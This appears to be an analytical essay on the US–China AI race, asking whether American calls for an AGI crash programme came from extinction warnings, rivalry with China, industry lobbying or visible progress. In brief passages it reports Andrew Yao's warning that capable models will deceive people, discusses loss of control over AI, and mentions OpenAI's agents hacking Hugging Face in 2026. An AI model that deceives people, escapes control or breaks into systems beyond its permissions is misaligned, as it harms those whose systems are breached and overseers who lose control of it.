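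After returning, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear understanding, though being "involved" in a decision is weaker than controlling it. The chip dispute continued throughout, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

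### Fear of AI or fear of falling behind

Some influential Chinese scientists share the fears expressed in the extinction statement. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both that statement and the pause letter, and told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that once models are intelligent enough, they will deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute. They don't speak for the government, but Chinese leaders are almost certainly aware of the control claim.

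Xi said in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The White House documents of 2025 contain nothing so direct. Still, it's not obvious what Xi meant by control. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems against both abuse and loss of control, and a one-party state has reasons unrelated to extinction to want AI under control. For example, its censors would also consider a chatbot out of control if it criticised the Communist Party.

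Chinese leaders did not commit in any of these statements to delaying a model, limiting the size of training runs or admitting inspectors. Trump has not offered any of this either. If Chinese leaders were very worried, one might expect them to make some sacrifice to reduce the danger. Xi also encouraged countries to use open-source AI, and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing countries. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. A government chiefly afraid of losing control would be wary of giving away its most capable systems, though it might think today's models are still safe enough to share.

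A more cynical reading is that Beijing wants to slow down the United States, which leads in AI, and win other countries to its side. Its official requests show little sign of the first aim. The obvious way to slow the United States would be to call for a pause or a limit on the largest training runs, but MIRI, which would have welcomed such a call, quotes none from a Chinese official. Chinese officials asked for access to chips, which would help China catch up without slowing anyone else. Rules made at the United Nations might constrain American companies later, and Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" suggests he sees that danger. But Chinese officials have kept their proposals too general to show whom the rules would bind.

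The evidence for the second aim is much better. China has offered developing countries training and free models, and it wants AI rules to come from the United Nations, where those countries have most of the votes. In Shanghai, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". On 28 September, Guo praised the dialogue with Washington and, in the same answer, repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. In November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked American visitors for more cooperation on AI but objected to overusing national security as a reason to restrict it, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*.

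Chinese officials could be motivated by both fear of AI and fear of falling behind. Either fear would lead them to say many of the same things, because a country that is behind has less to lose from restraint. If China took the lead, a government that had only wanted to restrain its rival would lose interest in AI risk. This has not been tested yet, but by July 2026 the commerce ministry was claiming that some Chinese models led the world, and Xi was still talking about human control four months later. That is slight evidence that he means it.

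Ding and Xi talked about reckless competition and loss of control, but neither said that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, which is the premise that matters most to American supporters of a race. They may still believe it, because they would have good reason not to tell Washington if they did.

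## Evidence on whether China was racing to AGI

Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He could have meant that China wants to lead the world in AI, that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, or that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build it. China plainly wants to lead, and several Chinese companies say AGI is their goal. But there is little public evidence of a government crash programme, which is the only one of the three that would have resembled what the Commission proposed.

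### Leading the world by 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced nations by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also admitted that China was short of high-end chips, core algorithms and top researchers.

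Businesses use the phrase "first-mover advantage" about any new market, so its use in the plan need not refer to the first premise of the argument for racing. The plan's numerical targets concern the size of an industry. Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete that the target of 1 trillion yuan for 2030 was too small for a government expecting AGI. He left out a second target, of more than 10 trillion yuan for related industries. That target makes the plan more ambitious than he suggested, but 10 trillion yuan is only about 7 percent of China's GDP in 2024.

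AI Plus, the government's main AI policy since 2024, aims to get people to use AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council called for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It listed uses in science, industry, consumer services, welfare, government and international cooperation, including crop breeding, housekeeping and elder care. It also supported research on new model designs and very large computing clusters, which would help a company trying to build AGI. But China could meet the adoption targets with systems much weaker than AGI. The policy resembles what Schmidt's commission recommended for the United States in 2021, when it expected power to come from using AI everywhere.

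### What Chinese companies say they are building

The founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more than the government does. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, collects their statements in an imaginary debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and wanted to lead the world.

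But Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said nobody knew how to reach AGI, and the start-up 01.AI had backed away from developing large general models.

Chinese founders may also mean something more modest by AGI than Aschenbrenner does. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a commercial reason for wanting it. He estimated that wages make up half of the world's GDP and reasoned that AI able to do most of what people can do would create the world's largest industry.

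A company could try to build AI able to do all human work without any thought of military dominance. But such AI could also do AI research, which is how Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to begin. The founders' modest definition is evidence of their motives, but it doesn't make their goal any safer.

In early 2025 these companies had far less money than their American rivals. Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and the major Chinese start-ups other than DeepSeek at no more than $3.3 billion each. DeepSeek had no outside investors, and its value was unknown.

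The founders of Zhipu and Moonshot spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next in January 2026, along with leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports a complaint at the summit that China had too few people willing to bet on entirely new approaches. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, asked the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and to treat small firms as fairly as large ones. He probably would not have needed to ask for this if the state had been running a crash programme through companies like his.

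### Was there a state crash programme?

The Believer's best evidence about the government is that in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", or systems that can do more than one kind of task. A couple of months later, an article in the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, used the phrase in the second sense and said that such systems were at an early stage.

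The industry ministry's response was small. It included the new term in a funding round that also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects aimed to have data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, came closer to the American argument. In the People's Daily in February 2025, he called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and said the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. An official who believed him would have a reason to race, but Gao directs a laboratory and does not set national policy.

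In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, and Alibaba soon promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI hardware over three years. These sums are not large compared with American spending. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures.

| Investor | Purpose | Billions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of China | the whole AI industry (planned) | 28 |
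| Alibaba | cloud and AI hardware (planned) | 17.5 |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture | computing for AI (planned) | 100 |
| Amazon | all capital spending, 2024 | 77.8 |
| Microsoft | all capital spending, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Google | all capital spending, 2024 | 52.6 |

The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and Stargate's was a promise. Money also buys more in China, though the difference is greater for buildings and salaries than for imported chips. On the other hand, the Bank of China's money was also meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, and state banks tend to avoid risky research. The Chinese government does not appear to have been spending whatever it takes to get AGI.

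The Believer answers that American export controls had left China without the chips for a bigger effort. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across many small and underused data centres. The number alone doesn't settle whether China could have made a bigger effort, because some chips are much faster and easier to connect than others. Still, a government racing to AGI would probably have gathered its best chips in a few places.

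ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in the debate, especially on government policy, because it found no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but ChinaTalk's article is one of their sources, so their assessment is only partly independent. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese founders contributed somewhat to that story by saying they wanted AGI, but they didn't say the Chinese state would use it to dominate the world.

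### Steve Hsu's trip to China

In November 2024 the physicist Steve Hsu spent three weeks in China and met investors and technologists in Beijing. Gwern Branwen summarised Hsu's account in the comment that Obsolete reprinted, writing, "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project." According to the summary, Chinese leaders had no interest in an AI arms race, were not funding one, and expected to copy whatever the Americans invented and make more money from it.

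Hsu himself gave a different impression in an episode of his podcast, Manifold. He found "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise and that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence. He said there were national plans to build the data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. He has since added that the government and companies plan together to stay at the frontier, but that people who expect a technological singularity are rare in China and certainly don't hold the top government posts.

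Hsu described a government determined to keep up, making more effort than Branwen reported but much less than a crash programme would involve. He is a weak source for either view because he said that much of what he had learned was confidential, and he didn't name the investors and technologists he had met.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The company did this mainly by having a model attempt maths and programming problems and rewarding correct answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out in full the month before. Anyone could download R1. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model, V3, cost under $6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The run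 used about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American rules. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day.

DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could come within months of the best published American models despite the export controls. But DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had paid for the work, so R1 was not evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI.

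American officials mostly used DeepSeek's R1 to support policies they already favoured. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI. In April a House committee on competition with China cited DeepSeek in calling for tighter chip controls. Officials could support looser domestic rules or stricter export controls without believing in AGI.

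Chinese leaders were also quick to claim DeepSeek's success. Within weeks Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi, though hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report, which later promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. Chinese companies put DeepSeek's models into everything from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

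### Chinese policy after the American calls to race

ChinaTalk said its conclusion could change if the Chinese government or major investors started concentrating resources on AGI and changed their tone in public. The Commission had already made its proposal by then, so any such shift could have been a response to it.

AI Plus first appeared in the Chinese government's work report in March 2024, before *Situational Awareness* was published. The State Council published its AI Plus targets in August 2025, a month after Trump's Action Plan described a race for dominance, but the new document mostly extended the existing initiative.

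In its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The subject takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and takes the word "explore" as a sign of doubt in Beijing. The Politburo used the same Chinese term in 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and should be translated as "general-purpose". Someone replied that a five-year plan sets the country's top priorities, so officials have more reason to act on it.

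*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the plan raises the status of AI but largely repeats AI Plus, in places almost word for word. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds a preference for wide use of AI over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. According to Janes, the plan also prioritizes military AI and unmanned systems, but China could want these without pursuing AGI.

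China did become more confident in its aim to lead. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government promised "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

DeepSeek's ownership has changed more than the wording of the plans has. According to Asia Society, the company was partly state-owned by mid-2026, and its value rested partly on expected long-term government support. Partial state ownership of a lab whose founder says he is aiming for AGI is closer to a national AGI project than anything publicly known in 2024, though still far from one. American talk of a race may have encouraged the state's investment, but R1's success would explain it just as well.

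Officials are a poor guide to how far China had caught up by 2026. In a clip played on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was second and "trailing substantially". China's commerce ministry claimed in July that some Chinese models led the world. Both had political reasons to describe the gap as they did. The size of the gap is also weak evidence of whether China is racing, since a company can catch up by copying, being efficient or working on cheaper models.

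In another clip on the podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", but the US government did not always act as if it were in one. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### What the Commission could have known

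The commissioners could have read the 2017 plan, the Politburo's statement and the People's Daily article explaining it before they made their proposal. They could also have found Chinese founders, including Liang, who said they wanted AGI. These sources would have supported a warning that China meant to lead in AI and that some of its companies were aiming at AGI. R1 was better evidence of what those companies could do, but it came two months after the commissioners' report and was little evidence of the government's plans.

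The commissioners also receive classified briefings, so they may have known of a programme that outsiders didn't. But Michael Kuiken asked his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them, and he would hardly have needed to if he could have shown them evidence of such a programme.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what Xi expects from AGI, or whether the military has its own project. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is serving a shopping app or training a model for the army. Even if no programme existed in 2024, the government could start one without much warning, because it now owns part of DeepSeek and could order other companies to pool their chips.

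## Competing explanations for the turn to racing

The commissioners called for an AGI programme although there was no public evidence that China had one, so the reasons for their proposal probably lie in the United States. The warnings may have convinced American officials that AGI would be decisive. Officials may instead have added AGI to an older contest with China, or listened to companies that wanted money and fewer rules. They may also have seen AI improve and drawn their own conclusions. The order of events, the reasons officials gave, the words they used and how they treated other technologies can help distinguish these explanations.

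| Actor | Date | Documented contact with warnings | Stated reasons | Loss of control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Commission on AI | March 2021 | One member, Jason Matheny, had written about human extinction | China could overtake the United States within a decade | Discussed only unreliable equipment | Proposals for research money and a lead in chips |
| Commerce Department | October 2022, October 2023 | CSET, whose main funder worries about catastrophe, had argued for controls | Chinese weapons and surveillance | Not mentioned | Chip controls |
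| Senator Mike Rounds | April 2023 | Brought up the pause letter at a hearing | Rivals would use a pause to get ahead | Shortened to "a risk to society" | No pause; his AGI bill in 2025 |
| Senate AI Working Group | May 2024 | Invited Bengio, Russell and Bourgon to a forum | Innovation and national security | "Doomsday scenarios", in the introduction | A request that committees define AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI | A small lead could decide a war | Unsolved but solvable | A widely read essay |
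| Biden White House | October 2024 | Some advisers came from CSET | Competitors might gain ground | Voluntary tests for autonomous malicious behaviour | Model testing, faster permits, protection from spies |
| The Commission | November 2024 | None known before the proposal | China might surprise the United States | Not mentioned in the proposal | No public AGI programme |
| Trump White House | July 2025 | Vance had read *AI 2027* | Global dominance in technology | Models "poorly understood" | Fewer rules, more exports, some testing |
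| Congress | December 2025 | A group that lobbies for safeguards welcomed the text | Adversaries might pursue AGI | An assessment of people's ability to override AI | A Pentagon committee |
| President Trump | September 2026 | Signed an accord with Amodei and other executives | Strict rules would help China | Left to the companies and their auditors | A voluntary accord |
| Chinese leaders | 2023 to 2026 | Chinese scientists signed the warnings of 2023 | Economic development | Mentioned often, with no limits on Chinese developers | Wide use of AI; talks with Washington |

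Rounds and Vance are the officials most clearly known to have encountered a warning, and neither called for a Manhattan Project. The Commission did, but nobody has shown that its members had read a warning first. This is only weak evidence against the idea that warnings produced the proposal, because the members may have read one without the public learning of it. The public knows what Vance had read mainly because a columnist asked him.

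### What an official could learn from a warning

An official can turn a warning of extinction into a reason to race by changing little of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think the first country to build superintelligence will overpower all the others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect similar technology on a similar timetable, but think that nobody will be able to control it. Supporters of a third view, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to do a great deal of human work without allowing any country to prevail over the rest.

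In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI held a position close to the replacement doctrine. An official who started from that position and believed everything in a warning of extinction from AI except the part about control would end up with the dominance doctrine.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes something similar in the Biden administration. It reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that American policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got it first permanent dominance. Researchers worried about catastrophe had been discussing these ideas for years. Transformer gives part of the credit to groups that Open Philanthropy funded, including CSET and RAND. Most of Transformer's own money also comes from Open Philanthropy,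 so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the funder's influence.

This is the best evidence that warnings shaped the race, and it fits the policies of 2023 and later. It fits the first chip controls less well, because the Commerce Department issued them a month before ChatGPT came out. Transformer also doesn't quote a Biden official giving AGI as the reason for a decision. There is little sign of borrowed wording, either. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, people who argue for racing don't usually use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". They could have adopted the idea without the term, but then their wording can't show where they got it.

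After the Commission's proposal, people in the AI safety movement argued online about their own responsibility. One critic wrote that the movement had always told people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful. He thought the movement could hardly be shocked when some of those people ignored the danger and wanted to build superintelligence first.

A defender of the movement asked what the alternative was. He said AGI's power would become fairly obvious as it arrived, and he wasn't willing to lie about it. He added that a substantial part of the movement had kept quiet about what AI could do and urged others to do the same, so it made no sense to blame everyone equally.

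Aschenbrenner was harder to disown because he had spent his early career inside the movement. One participant doubted that he would have written his essay without the movement's ideas and mentors. Another replied that those mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race. The second also said that nobody would have built the atomic bomb without the physicists of the 1930s, but that better ethical norms among physicists might not have prevented it. Someone who had joined the movement about ten years earlier thought that in 2016 it would have shunned anyone who wrote such an essay.

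The critics are probably right that Aschenbrenner learned much of his argument from people who feared AI. Their claim that silence would have prevented the race is weaker, because it depends on how soon officials would have recognised AI's power for themselves.

### Rivalry with China came first

The timing of events supports the rivalry explanation. After China published its AI plan in 2017, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were already studying the dangers of such talk in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). In 2019 Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, cited Chinese ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

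Officials' statements also fit the explanation that rivalry with China drove the turn to racing. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. The Commission's later warning about quantum computers fits too, because nobody had called them an extinction risk.

The strongest evidence comes from officials who thought AGI was far off and still wanted to beat China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, said winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. That is a contest for customers, which has no finish line. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes Trump's Action Plan as treating AI like "a contest with a single finish line and a single victor", which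 fits the plan's title, "Winning the Race", but not Sacks's account of winning. His views suggest that the rivalry with China was enough to produce talk of a race without the warnings.

Rivalry with China is too general to explain why anyone chose AGI. An official who wanted to beat China at everything could have put chips, shipbuilding or quantum computing first in 2024. The Commission chose a technology that did not exist and asked for a crash programme to build it. Michael Kuiken's explanation, that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed, suggests he got the goal from the AI industry.

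### What companies gained from the race

Sam Altman asked the US government for something like the Commission's programme in 2017, seven years before the Commission did, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that he was only using the claim as a sales pitch. If the report is accurate, a company had linked AGI, China and the Manhattan Project long before Aschenbrenner did. That doesn't mean the pitch reached Kuiken, and it seems to have failed at the time.

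Other executives cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Testifying to the Senate in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition could leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. He was still making a similar argument in an August 2026 essay, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them.

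OpenAI's comments on Trump's Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite Chinese competition as a reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI and relax copyright rules on training data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give copyright as their example of a specific rule that companies oppose by citing the race. Whether AI companies have to pay writers for training data has little to do with who would win a war, so OpenAI's own interest explains its copyright argument better than national security does.

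In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety rules because it has to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows companies down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He doubts all three. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a company that skipped safety tests to gain a few months would soon lose that lead. If every country drops its rules for the same reason, they all end up with less protection and in about the same position in the race.

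Abiri's figures come from benchmark tests, and a two percent difference on a benchmark might mean a larger difference in military or research use. Supporters of racing would also say that past leads were short because AI had not yet begun to improve itself. His argument is strongest against the companies' ordinary requests, such as relief from state laws, where nobody claims that one more month will determine the long-term outcome.

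AI companies also have a reason to talk about AGI rather than their current products. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them. Such promises can keep attracting investors for years. Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks nobody has shown that AGI is technically feasible. That view has become harder to defend as models have improved, but companies can exaggerate AGI even if it turns out to work.

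It is harder to show that lobbying changed what officials believed. Lobbyists choose arguments they expect to succeed, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. If so, the companies were using a rivalry that officials already cared about. The companies also disagreed about what that rivalry required. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and each said its policy would help America win.

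The companies didn't always get their way. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On the other hand, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of Trump's first acts was to cancel Biden's requirement that AI companies report basic safety information. Companies had good reason to welcome the change, though Trump had promised it during his campaign.

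### Progress that anyone could see

One explanation is that officials in 2023 could see that AI was improving by using ChatGPT themselves, without a philosopher, general or lobbyist telling them. The timing fits, since according to Transformer, Biden's officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out. This explanation also requires the fewest assumptions about who talked to whom.

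Some of the most impressive results came too late to have influenced the Commission's proposal. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month after the proposal. Amadori and colleagues report that its scores in competitive programming matched those of the 175th best of 150,000 contestants. The commissioners had seen only weaker systems, and in May 2024 four senators who had seen similar systems still asked whether AGI was likely.

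Progress also doesn't explain the choice to race. European politicians saw the same products as American politicians, and the European Union passed a law to regulate AI in 2024. The Chinese government set out to spread AI through its economy. Europe had less to gain from a race because it had no company close to the lead, but China had strong companies and still didn't put AGI first.

Visible progress helps explain why officials accepted the warning that AI would become powerful but neglected the warning that it might escape control. From 2022 onward, anyone could see evidence that AI was becoming powerful. Until OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, evidence that it might escape control came mostly from laboratory tests, which few officials read about. An official who believed only what he could see would have accepted the first warning years before the second, even with no bias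 towards racing. Washington did pay more attention to control that autumn, though it settled for voluntary measures.

### Why appeals to humanity tend to lose

The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a more general reason why warnings about a common danger can end in competition. He asked who is supposed to be in danger when politicians "securitize" an issue, meaning that they present it as a threat to survival. In *existential security* (Sears 2020), the answer is humankind, which states protect through mutual restraint and by making societies more resilient. In the more familiar kind of securitization, the answer is the nation, usually threatened by another nation, and the government protects it by becoming stronger than its enemy.

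Sears developed this into a theory of why great powers fail to deal with threats to everyone. He presented the finished theory on the last day of his life, according to Global Policy's *Two meetings*. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, he examined cases including the atomic bomb, climate change and AI. He found that appeals to protect humanity fail when the great powers don't agree that the common danger comes before their rivalry. These appeals compete with appeals to national security because the two call for opposite measures. A government that fears the Soviet Union wants more atomic bombs, even though the danger of the bomb itself is a reason for every country to stop building them.

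In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. It meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wouldn't agree to stop work on a bomb until the Americans gave theirs up. Each country could say it supported control and still see the other's terms as a threat. Scientists who had warned of a danger to mankind had helped bring the subject to governments' attention, but then lost influence to officials who were focused on the Soviet Union.

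*Situational Awareness* focuses much more on the nation than on humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and his "existential race" is the one with China. He also warns about losing control of AI, but the opponent he describes is usually a government.

Sears counted some attempts as partial successes, including the protection of the ozone layer and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), think no such attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. They blame a habit of "eternalizing" global threats, which lets policymakers treat a danger as permanent instead of as an emergency they could end. Somebody would also have to run an emergency declared on behalf of all mankind, and Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential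 security* whether the policy Sears wanted would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

Sears's theory explains well why an official might hear "this could kill everyone" and worry about China. It fits American policy less well, because Washington adopted the language of an emergency but, apart from the chip controls, few of the extraordinary measures. A government that saw AGI as a matter of national survival would not have left it to private companies or let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

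### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has written about race rhetoric since 2018 and now calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a dangerous fiction. In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and that the race is really between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

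He accepts that AGI could be decisive. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he breaks the strong version of the story into assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he regards the claim that two governments are already racing towards it as fiction.

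He considers the story dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling. It also makes life harder for people in China who want safety rules. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the same of Trump's newly released Action Plan.

His argument is strongest on what China was doing, where budgets and policy documents support him. It explains less fully how Americans came to believe the story. He and his co-authors put much of the responsibility on technology companies, but in 2018 he and Stephen Cave wrote that race rhetoric also reflected real changes, including China's published plan to lead the world in AI. Americans could therefore have sincerely believed the story even if it was false.

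### The missile gap

Lovely compared the Commission's claim about China with the missile gap of the late 1950s. That episode shows how rivalry, fear and private interest can support each other. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket built to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American analysts estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, and manufacturers stood to profit.

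In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary told reporters that there was no missile gap. Satellite photographs confirmed this by autumn. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. If the race to AGI follows the same pattern, better information about China might change little, because by the time it arrived, companies and agencies would have other reasons to continue.

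The comparison with the missile gap fails in part because the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles and the Americans were wrong about how many, whereas the dispute over AGI is about whether the Chinese government is trying to build it at all. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes a large Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications, but says that policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology. Americans could therefore be right that China is competing hard but mistaken about its goal.

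Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Chinese leaders have made no such boast about AGI, though some company founders have come close. Satellite photographs ended that belief after about four years, but they reveal much less about data centres. A mistaken belief about AGI could therefore last much longer, including a mistaken belief that China isn't trying to build it.

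### A motive and an object

These explanations are compatible. Rivalry gives officials a reason to want the lead in whatever matters most, and a warning can persuade them that AGI matters most. They would then race for AGI, even though the people who warned them wanted the opposite.

A comparison of governments gives some support to the idea that a race to AGI required worry about both China and AGI. In 2023 British ministers heard the warnings but had little chance of winning a race, and they held a safety summit. Sacks and Krishnan wanted to beat China but didn't expect AGI soon, and they tried to sell American technology abroad. Biden's advisers, if Transformer is right about them, were worried about both, and they tightened limits on China's access to chips. However, these governments differed in many other ways, and the evidence about Biden's advisers is second-hand.

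Some people both fear catastrophe from AI and want democracies to lead in building it. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement, and a year later his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out a plan for democracies to gain military superiority. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from RAND. The democracies would keep key chips from their rivals and offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they moved towards democracy. His positions may be consistent, since someone who fears careless developers may want careful ones to be ahead, but an official could adopt his strategy without sharing his fear.

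The warnings may also have reached officials through the companies, which would make the two influences hard to separate. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, he told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which became another leading developer. If Kuiken learned from such companies that everyone was headed towards AGI, he may have taken his goal indirectly from people who feared it, without hearing their warning.
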